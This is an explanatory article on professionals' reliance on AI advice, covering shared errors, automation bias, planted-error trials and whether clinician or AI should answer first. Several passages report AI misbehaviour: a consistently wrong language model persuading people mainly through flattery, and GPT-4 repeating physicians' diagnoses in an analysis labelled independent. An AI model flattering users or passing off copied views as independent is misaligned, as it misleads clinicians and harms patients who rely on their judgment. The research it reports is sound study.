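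These doctors may have been more reassured than they should have been. If most clinicians withhold fluids from such patients because they all learned the same rule, their agreement is stronger evidence that the plan is normal than that it is right.

Some doctors were also reassured when the system showed no significant difference in deaths between two treatments. One concluded that "you could have done anything here". But a comparison of 100 patients can easily miss an important difference. If 50 patients received each treatment, and 20% of one group and 30% of the other died, the difference would not be statistically significant. The study examined how the doctors reasoned, so it doesn't show whether the plans they felt surer about were better for patients.

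### Repeated opinions

People also tend to treat one repeated opinion as several separate pieces of evidence. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on advice in which people trusted redundant opinions that agreed but discounted independent opinions that conflicted. People could therefore be more confident when they had less information. The same researchers cite another experiment in which participants considered how strongly a partner agreed with them, but not how strongly a partner disagreed.

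Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a yes-or-no diagnosis, and three advisers who are each right 75% of the time agree with her. If their errors are independent of hers and of each other's, she should be about 98% sure. If the second and third advisers only repeat the first, she should be about 82% sure, the same as if she had asked one. If she puts the same question to a language model three times in different words, she could mistake repeated answers for independent ones.

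### Trust without feedback

A professional who uses an AI system every day also forms a view of how reliable it is. If she seldom learns the correct answers, she may judge it by how often it agrees with her.

A professional can roughly judge an adviser's accuracy by how often they agree, provided their errors are independent. If she is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, she will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases, but with one who is right 60% of the time in only 54%. She can improve her estimate by considering how sure she was each time, since an adviser who contradicts her is probably wrong when she is certain but may well be right when she is guessing.

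*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) tested what happens when errors are not independent. The researchers repeatedly gave 46 lay volunteers a brief look at two boxes of dots. Each time, the volunteers said which box held more dots and how sure they were, heard an adviser's opinion, and gave a final answer. The advisers were recorded voices with photographs, presented as people rather than AI systems. The researchers kept the task hard enough that the volunteers were right about 70% of the time.

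There were four advisers. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and within each pair, one agreed with the volunteer in 80% of cases and the other in 60%. The design implies the following chances that a volunteer's first answer was right:

| Adviser | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 81% | 25% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 92% | 38% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 69% | 75% |
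| Inaccurate, agrees less | 75% | 63% |

The inaccurate adviser who frequently agreed with volunteers endorsed their wrong answers slightly more often than their right ones, so this adviser's agreement should have made them a little less sure. The accurate adviser who agreed less often gave the most valuable confirmation.

Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They trusted accurate advisers more, although they also gave some extra trust to advisers who often agreed with them. The other half received no feedback on individual answers. They gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy did somewhat increase an adviser's influence on their answers, but agreement increased it more.

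The dot task is very different from medical practice, and a doctor has other ways to judge a system, such as published trials. But the experiment shows why shared errors can lead to misplaced trust. If two systems are equally accurate, the one that makes the same mistakes as a doctor will agree with her more often, and without feedback it will seem more reliable to her.

Conversation does not seem to solve this problem. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the earlier conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them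 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the good model persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, so participants did not become warier of the bad model. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants.

The questions were hard for people. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two answers got only 47% right. A professional who knows her subject would notice more of a model's mistakes, but probably not the ones she would make herself.

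### Errors that nobody looks for

A professional's trust in the system can build on itself. Each time the system agrees with her, she trusts it a little more, so she checks less the next time it agrees. If she doesn't check, she never finds the errors they both make, and so has no reason to trust it less.

The earlier example of 1,000 X-rays shows how this distorts her view. She was right about 800, the system was right about 850, and both were wrong about 100. If she investigates only the 150 X-rays on which they disagree, she will find 100 mistakes of her own and 50 of the system's. Unless the shared errors come to light in some other way, she will think that she is right 90% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time, and they are never wrong when they agree. They are actually wrong in 12% of the cases where they agree.

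*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* similarly argues that a system's random errors will probably go unnoticed when the doctor agrees with it. Evidence that agreement reduces checking is more limited. In the symptom experiment, volunteers took an average of 2.7 seconds to settle on a final diagnosis after agreement and 6.0 seconds after disagreement. Some of that difference is sensible, since disagreement gives people more to think about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which people examined an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

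These findings come from separate experiments, many of them with lay people. They make the loop plausible, but they don't show how quickly it develops in a clinic or how often other events interrupt it, such as a patient coming back in pain with a fracture that the doctor and the system both missed.

People do not always want agreement. Park and colleagues asked 121 lay people to choose among three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas. They most often (40% of the time) chose one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Moral dilemmas rarely have a correct answer, so people may be more willing to explore them than to reopen a diagnosis. But an experienced intensive-care doctor told Sivaraman and colleagues that a useful system would interrupt habits of thought and prompt a second look.

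An AI system's explanation can sometimes help people notice an error they share with the system. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people read radiology reports with help from an AI system. When both the reader and the system were wrong, seeing the explanation shifted readers towards the correct answer. A bad explanation may alert the reader to a wrong conclusion they would otherwise have accepted. But the melanoma system also explained its answers, and the clinicians still kept 87% of the wrong diagnoses it had confirmed.

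A more direct remedy is to check a random sample of agreements. If the radiologist rechecked 5% of the 850 X-rays on which she and the system agreed, she would look at about 43 and could expect to find five shared errors, enough to show her that she and the system can agree and both be wrong.

### When reassurance is useful

A professional can also be less sure than she should be. Suppose a doctor feels 80% sure of her judgment about each patient in a group and is right about 96% of them. She may order scans they don't need, postpone treatment while she waits for the results, or refer them to a specialist who will agree with her. If a system's agreement raises her confidence to 96%, she can safely do less of this.

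Some of the doctors who treated the sepsis cases described this kind of benefit. Intensive-care doctors often withdraw treatments one at a time to make sure the patient remains stable. One said that giving a drug to remove excess fluid felt "a little bit of a bold thing" while the patient still needed drugs to support blood pressure, and that it helped when the system's figures supported doing so. Such reassurance could spare a patient days of unnecessary treatment if the figures were sound, but it could encourage a doctor to act too soon if they were not.

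None of the experiments described here counted the tests, referrals or days of delay that reassurance prevented. To measure the benefit of reassurance, a trial would have to record what professionals did after the system agreed with them, and follow patients for long enough to discover errors that the professional and the system had both made. A drop in testing would not be enough to show a benefit, because unjustified confidence also reduces testing.

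In the X-ray example, suppose the radiologist normally orders a follow-up scan for every patient but stops doing so when the system agrees with her. If the system's errors are independent of hers, she avoids 71 scans per 100 patients and leaves 3 mistakes uncorrected. With the larger overlap in errors, she avoids 85 scans but leaves 10 mistakes uncorrected. A hospital that counted only the scans saved would prefer the second system, although it leaves more than three times as many mistakes uncorrected.

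## What do professionals do when the AI disagrees with them?

If an AI system disagrees with a professional on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. She can switch to its answer or keep her own, so there are four possible outcomes: she corrects a mistake, keeps a mistake, keeps a right answer, or abandons a right answer.

Researchers often summarise these outcomes with two measures that Schemmer and others proposed. Relative AI reliance is the share of a professional's initial errors that she corrects when the system is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initial right answers that she keeps when the system is wrong. A professional who always knew when to take the system's advice would score 100% on both. Neither measure counts disagreements in which she and the system are both wrong, which can happen when there are more than two possible answers.

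### Why overall accuracy can mislead

In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays with independent errors, the radiologist and the system disagreed about 290. The system was right about 170 of these and the radiologist was right about 120. Suppose two radiologists both have this record, but when they disagree with the system, Reader A often changes her answer to match the system's and Reader B rarely does.

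| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer corrected | 136 | 68 |
| Wrong answer kept | 34 | 102 |
| Right answer kept | 48 | 116 |
| Right answer abandoned | 72 | 4 |
| Share of errors corrected (relative AI reliance) | 80% | 40% |
| Share of right answers kept (relative self-reliance) | 40% | 97% |
| Right overall, including 680 agreements | 864 | 864 |

Both readers finish with 864 correct answers, compared with 800 for either of them alone and 850 for the system. A study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them. But Reader A abandoned 72 right answers after wrong advice from the system, while Reader B kept 102 wrong answers despite correct advice.

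The difference matters if the system changes. Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner, the system's accuracy drops to 70%, and neither reader notices. If, when the system disagrees, they still correct the same share of their wrong answers and keep the same share of their right ones, Reader B will be right 848 times and Reader A only 768 times, fewer than if she had worked alone. If a new version of the system is right 95% of the time, Reader A will do better, with 928 correct answers to Reader B's 875.

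Adding the share of errors corrected to the share of right answers kept gives a rough test of whether a professional can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will correct 60% of her errors and keep 40% of her right answers. Her total is 100%, as it would be at any other switching rate. A total above 100% means she switches more often when the system is right than when it is wrong. Reader A's total is 120% and Reader B's is 137%.

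In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians recorded an answer, then saw the answer of a language model that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The system was right in 171 cases in which a physician had first been wrong, and the physicians corrected 110 of these errors (64%). It was wrong in 48 cases in which a physician had first been right, and the physicians abandoned 17 of those right answers for the wrong advice (35%). They switched more often when the advice was right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The paper's overall count of right answers lost is 23. If both counts cover the same decisions, the physicians also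 dropped six right answers that the system had confirmed.

The counts imply that the system alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all its answers. But they would also have given up all 48 correct answers of their own that it contradicted.

### Experiments with wrong advice

A good system seldom gives wrong advice, so an ordinary study may contain few cases of it. Researchers can collect more by planting errors.

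*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an early experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

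When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded more than half of these mammograms wrongly. The radiologists might have made some of those errors without any suggestion from the AI. They also had some reason to trust the product after it gave ten correct answers in a row. In daily use, they would probably stop trusting a system that was wrong 12 times in 40.

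Experience made a larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI markings. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marking and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, one unusually cautious person could change the result.

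Doctors can also be misled by a language model that they choose to consult. In 2025, Qazi and others ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

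Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably lowered the scores of those who read them by more than these averages show.

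The trial shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but it had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also compared only final answers, so it doesn't show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis and how many never reached one.

Planted errors test only whether people resist wrong advice. A physician who ignored the system altogether would be unaffected by the errors but would also get no benefit from its correct answers.

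### Professionals who seldom switch

Reporting radiographers have extra training and write diagnoses based on X-rays. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 of them across the United Kingdom and showed each one 18 sets of X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. The radiographers first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw a heatmap, which colours the areas of the image that most influenced the AI system, and finally the system's verdict of normal or abnormal. Only two said they would change their minds in response to both the heatmap and the verdict.

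This result is less striking than it sounds, because the system's verdict matched the radiographers' majority view on 26 of 30 sets, so they had few reasons to switch. They found the heatmaps less convincing, disagreeing with them 46% of the time on abnormal X-rays. The less they agreed with a heatmap, the less they trusted the system.

Nobody can say whether the radiographers were right to keep their own judgment when the system disagreed. The X-rays had no established diagnoses, so Rainey and colleagues used the radiographers' majority view as the correct answer, even though the radiographers often disagreed among themselves. A radiographer who agreed with the majority against the system was therefore always counted as right.

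DrAid, an AI program used in Vietnamese hospitals, lists possible findings on a chest X-ray, and the radiologist decides which ones go into the report. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) compared the program's output with the final reports for 9,775 patients at one hospital. Averaged across findings, the two disagreed in 6.5% of cases, though the rates listed for the individual findings average 5.3%.

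That average makes disagreement seem rarer than it was, because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and the program and the radiologist usually agreed that they were absent. But in 27% of patients, they disagreed about whether the X-ray was clear. The published rates imply that the program found something to report and the radiologist didn't in about 19% of patients, and that the reverse was true in about 8%.

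The radiologist's response depended heavily on the finding. The final report included the program's finding about 83% of the time when it was a nodule, but only about 14% of the time when it was a widening of the space between the lungs. Someone who always trusted or always distrusted the program would not show such a difference. But a single radiologist read more than 99% of these X-rays, so the figures reflect one person's habits.

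They also don't show who was right, because the radiologist's report was the only standard. The radiologist used DrAid while reading the images, so some of the agreement may have come from accepting findings that he or she would not otherwise have reported.

Professionals can notice bad advice in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a computed risk score for each case, and a fault once made some of these scores wrong. De-Arteaga and others found in 2020 that the screeners often overrode the miscalculated scores. Screeners who know other facts about a family can check the score against them, but a radiologist with only an image may have nothing to check the AI's advice against.

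### Confidence, stakes and time

A professional who feels sure of her answer is less likely to give it up. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw an AI system's answer. When it differed from theirs, they adopted it 82% of the time if their confidence was 1 and 36% if it was 5.

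Some pattern of this kind makes sense. If a professional's errors on a yes-or-no question are independent of the system's, the earlier formula implies that she should switch when her confidence in her answer is lower than the system's accuracy. Suppose the system is right 85% of the time. A radiologist who was 60% sure before it disagreed now has a 21% chance of being right, so she should switch. One who was 95% sure still has a 77% chance, so she should keep her answer.

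This works only if her confidence is well calibrated. The students got 37% of the puzzles right on their own, yet rated their confidence at 3.66 on average. The researchers had told them that the AI system was right about 76% of the time, so many probably kept answers they should have dropped. Cohen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and radiologists may know their own limits better than students solving unfamiliar puzzles.

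The stakes may matter too. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had online workers in Japan make predictions about strangers, with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. When predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, participants corrected 59% of their errors and kept 49% of their right answers. They were more reluctant to switch when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, so they kept 73% of their right answers but corrected only 36% of their errors. Some said they could not let an AI take responsibility for a decision about reoffending.

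Time pressure can have the opposite effect. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathology staff moved closer to the program's estimate when they had a ten-second timer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial warning that the usual time pressures on clinicians will probably make errors from automation bias worse. The editorial is giving an opinion, not a measurement, but a doctor in a hurry has less chance to find out why the system disagrees.

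### Explanations, sources and stated certainty

Explanations from the system often make its advice more persuasive, whether the advice is right or wrong. They help a professional judge the advice only if they make right advice more persuasive than wrong advice.

Citations seem to have had this effect on the dermatology physicians. Chanda and colleagues asked them whether each source the system cited supported its answer.

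| | Errors corrected when the system was right | Right answers kept when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The totals are 112% with apparent support and 126% without it. So when a source seemed to support the answer, the physicians were much more willing to switch, but no better at judging when to switch.

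Physicians had reason to take the sources seriously. When most of them judged that at least one source supported the system's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But a source can support a wrong answer, or seem to support an answer when it doesn't. The citations also may not have caused physicians to switch, because the physicians judged the sources themselves, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

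Other studies suggest a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led participants to correct more of their errors than explanations based only on features of the case. But participants who saw examples kept fewer of their right answers than those who saw no explanation. Each effect could have been anywhere from very small to large.

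*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. AuntMinnieEurope's article also describes a study by Jabbour and others, in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

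Cohen and colleagues found an exception. They chose ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, of which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four wrongly, and gave them to 80 students with the model's answers. Students who saw only the answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and found the correct answer in 27.5% of the cases where the model was wrong. Students who also saw the model's explanations accepted 89.2% of the right answers and found the correct answer in 47.5% of the cases where the model was wrong.

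Those students answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for the model alone. The explanations therefore helped them both accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, although the students still missed more than half of its errors.

Explanations did not help in the same way with visual puzzles. In another experiment with 100 students, those who saw explanations written by a language model recovered from only 16% of its errors. In the first experiment, students became more confident but no more accurate after reading or viewing an explanation.

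Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a picture. If so, a doctor might find it easier to check an explanation against a patient's notes than against a scan. But the experiments also used different models and explanations, so the difference may have other causes.

A system can also show a probability for each possible answer. On the visual puzzles, students who saw these probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the system's errors, the best result of any group, but this could have been chance. The probabilities did not help on the LSAT questions, where students who saw them got 47% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers. The system often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities were a poor guide to when to doubt it.

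Professionals can switch to the same answer for good or bad reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiologists in training why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed the grade, they sometimes said the system had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly said it was because they trusted the system. A radiologist who looks again and sees the missed spot has new evidence from the image, while one who defers is relying only on the system's track record.

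Most research on these influences has studied people outside the professions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice at the right times, and 20 of them used novices. Attempts to improve reliance, such as explanations, helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Asking for a third opinion

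A third opinion seems a natural way to settle a disagreement, and its value depends on how independent it is of the first two. Suppose the radiologist sends her 290 disagreements to a colleague who is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of hers and the system's. If she goes with the majority, she can expect to be right on 232 of them, and on 912 of the original 1,000 cases.

Suppose she asks a second AI system instead. It is right 85% of the time, but it is wrong on half of the X-rays the first system gets wrong. It will pick the right answer in about 215 of the disagreements, which gives her 895 correct answers overall. The colleague is more useful despite being less accurate, though in practice two radiologists will also share some errors.

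People must also respond sensibly to the third opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this by giving people another opinion alongside an AI system's recommendation. People who always saw the extra opinion accepted the AI's wrong advice less often, but also rejected its correct advice more often, whether the opinion came from a peer or another AI model. People who could choose when to ask a peer sometimes avoided rejecting more correct advice.

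Tsuchiya and Baba compared advice from one, three and five AI systems. The systems were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Participants made 50 predictions each, giving their own answer before they saw the advice. Average accuracy on the income prediction task was 70.6% with one system and 73.7% with three. Advice from three systems also improved predictions about whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, but not predictions about reoffending. Five systems were not significantly better than one on any task.

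Participants paid close attention to whether the three advisers were unanimous. The table shows what participants did when most of the advisers disagreed with them.

| Task | Errors corrected, unanimous panel | Errors corrected, split panel | Right answers kept, unanimous panel | Right answers kept, split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
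| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

The two shares add up to between 91% and 111% in every case. Participants switched much more often when the panel was unanimous, but showed little ability to tell when the panel was wrong. One wrote that after repeatedly seeing views different from their own, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." This rule made some sense, since unanimous panels were right more often than split ones, but it would work badly for a doctor consulting several language models that share many errors.

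A single dissenting adviser made participants more cautious. On the reoffending task, they switched to the majority's answer 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed and 38% of the time when the panel split four to one. Advice from a panel split three to two did not significantly improve their accuracy on any task. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not measurably change accuracy.

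Several models can also provide a warning instead of more opinions. In a protocol dated December 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a second trial to test such a warning, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the results. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted serious errors, this time in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average score from three models from different families.

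Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show how much of it came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. Other models may easily spot a mistake that a researcher inserted, but they are more likely to miss one that ChatGPT makes itself, because they may make it too.

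Sanchez and colleagues propose getting a third opinion only for certain disagreements. If a radiologist rejects a serious finding that the AI system probably got right, the program would automatically send the X-ray to another reader. The second reader would answer only whether the patient has the condition, without seeing the radiologist's or the system's conclusion, and so couldn't simply side with one of them.

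The researchers estimated that a redesigned version of DrAid could include this step and still reduce radiologists' work by 4.8%, assuming it sent 5% of disagreements about serious findings to a second reader. The estimate also depends on their guesses about how long each task takes, so a hospital would need to time its radiologists before relying on this figure.

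## Who should give an opinion first, the professional or the AI?

The order in which a professional and an AI system give their opinions matters because whoever answers second may have seen the first answer and moved towards it. If each judges the case without seeing the other's opinion, combining the two gives the same result whichever came first.

When the AI gives its opinion first, that opinion can influence the professional's. Forming her own opinion first protects her from this, but she can then influence the AI if she includes her view with the question.

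### The case for deciding first

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) cites a study by Ly and others of anchoring in emergency departments, where staff record a patient's reason for coming before the doctor sees the patient. Doctors in the study underdiagnosed conditions that the recorded reason did not mention.

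An AI system's answer could have the same effect. A radiologist who reads "no fracture" before she looks at an X-ray may search it less thoroughly. If she has to record her own answer first, she will at least have searched the X-ray without that influence. Her recorded answers also show how often she is right without help and how often she changes her mind after seeing the AI's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether an interface can make people think before they accept a system's advice. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in each with one that tasted similar but had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, and some of its suggestions were wrong.

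Some workers saw the suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In the first, workers made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the second, they saw it only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

Workers who used the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. But they still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Workers gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, who may need the help most.

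Other experiments with lay people found smaller benefits from deciding first, or none. It is also unclear whether the order affects what people learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. About eight days later, those who had seen the evidence before the AI's answer during practice did no better than those who had seen the answer first.

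### Radiologists who committed themselves first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI program estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those it put at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the program's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the output, and could then revise them.

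The final answers matched the program's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. These figures overstate the program's influence on both groups, because it flagged only 11% of findings, and a radiologist who reported nothing would also have matched it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are more informative. Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 71% of them, and those who gave their own opinion first reported 65%.

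The researchers also compared findings just above and just below the 60% mark. The program gave these findings similar estimates but flagged only the ones above the mark. Among radiologists who saw the output immediately, the share of findings reported rose from 20% just below the mark to 48% just above it. Among those who gave their own opinion first, it rose only from 25% to 40%.

Seeing the output early made radiologists agree with the program more whether it was right or wrong. The researchers examined this on findings that radiologists seldom dispute:

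| | Accuracy when the program was right | Accuracy when the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the output with the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| Recorded their own answers first | 94% | 66% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% and 90%, while the program alone scored 94%. The influence was also weakest for findings that need immediate care, where a mistake would matter most. Radiologists in the two groups reported 67% and 65% of the urgent findings the program flagged, and 76% and 65% of the less urgent ones.

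Answering first protected the radiologists from the program's errors, but they also gained little from its correct answers. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the program's. The published accuracy and agreement rates imply that the program was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. The radiologists often spent little time on its output. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes extra effort and that people find it hard to reverse a decision.

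The radiologists could also say that they would ask a colleague about a finding. When they reported something the program had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's view 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had decided first. For urgent findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. So the radiologists who decided first were less likely to investigate a disagreement, even though much of the value of a second opinion comes from doing so. These rates are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a colleague at all.

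Radiologists who gave their opinion first said the program was useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to say it made them faster, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

The trial had only 19 participants, too few to reliably detect small differences in accuracy. Each participant saw a single image per dog, without the animal's history. The researchers chose images on which radiologists had previously disagreed, and used the view of at least half of those radiologists as the correct answer.

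### A trial with 70 physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with a language model. Seventy American physicians, almost all specialists in internal medicine, had one hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two other physicians scored each set of answers without knowing who had written it or how.

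The researchers gave a version of GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse the case itself, then produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one. The physician could then discuss the case with it. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before they gave their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary sources such as Google and medical reference works, then consulted the model and either revised or kept their answers.

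Physicians scored an average of 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the AI-second group. The AI-second group had averaged 75% with ordinary sources alone, before seeing the model's analysis. These physicians' rise to 82% therefore includes anything they gained by looking at the case again. A group that revised its answers without an AI system would have shown the size of that gain.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from almost eight points in favor of AI-first work to almost two points in favor of AI-second work. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it cannot show that the two orders are equally good.

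The model alone scored higher than either group, but not significantly. The paper gives the model's score as 90% in the summary, 87% in the results, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The model listed seven next steps without ranking them, and the researchers scored the first three as if they were its best.

The order made a clearer difference to what the researchers call actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and next steps. On these, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher than AI-second physicians. The true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 16 points, and this was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs confirmation in another trial.

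AI-second physicians still improved on these decisions after they consulted the model. Their scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The decisions were worth up to four points per case. In eight cases, physicians went from zero points to four, while only one of the 12 drops was larger than one point. In total, they gained 102 points and lost 13. But points on a written test are a poor measure of harm, since a single wrong next step could injure a real patient.

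These physicians revised their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. A third of them asked the model nothing after its first analysis, but everyone in that group still changed something in their answers. The physicians may have revised more partly because they received a written critique of their reasoning, while the radiologists received only flags and percentages. The physicians also had to state whether they were keeping or revising their answers, which may have contributed.

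In the trial, 96% of the AI-first group and 97% of the AI-second group said the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Average scores rose too, so some of this confidence was justified. But the researchers did not ask how sure the physicians were about each case, so the trial cannot show whether they also became surer in the 12 cases where their decisions got worse.

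### When the system has seen the professional's answer

Physicians in the AI-second group, who answered before the AI did, pasted the case and their own answers into the system together. The model was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering anything the physician had written, but the researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that it had not.

Everett and colleagues therefore sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the model's diagnoses with those that AI-second physicians had given before consulting it. When the model had been given a physician's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had been given only the patient's details. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

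The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the sample came from only two of the six patients. But the difference between 14 matches out of 29 and one out of 29 is too large to attribute to chance. A language model generates its answer from all the text it has received, and an instruction to disregard some of that text does not remove it.

This undermines the comparison table that physicians saw, which marked each diagnosis as coming from the physician, the model or both. A physician who read "both" would naturally take it as confirmation, but the model might only have repeated what she had typed, which is weaker evidence than an independent opinion. Copying may also help explain why AI-second physicians did worse on actionable decisions, since a model that repeats a physician's ideas has less room to offer new ones.

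*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* examined the problem on a larger scale, with 21 versions and settings of eight language models and 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models first diagnosed each case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do their own analysis.

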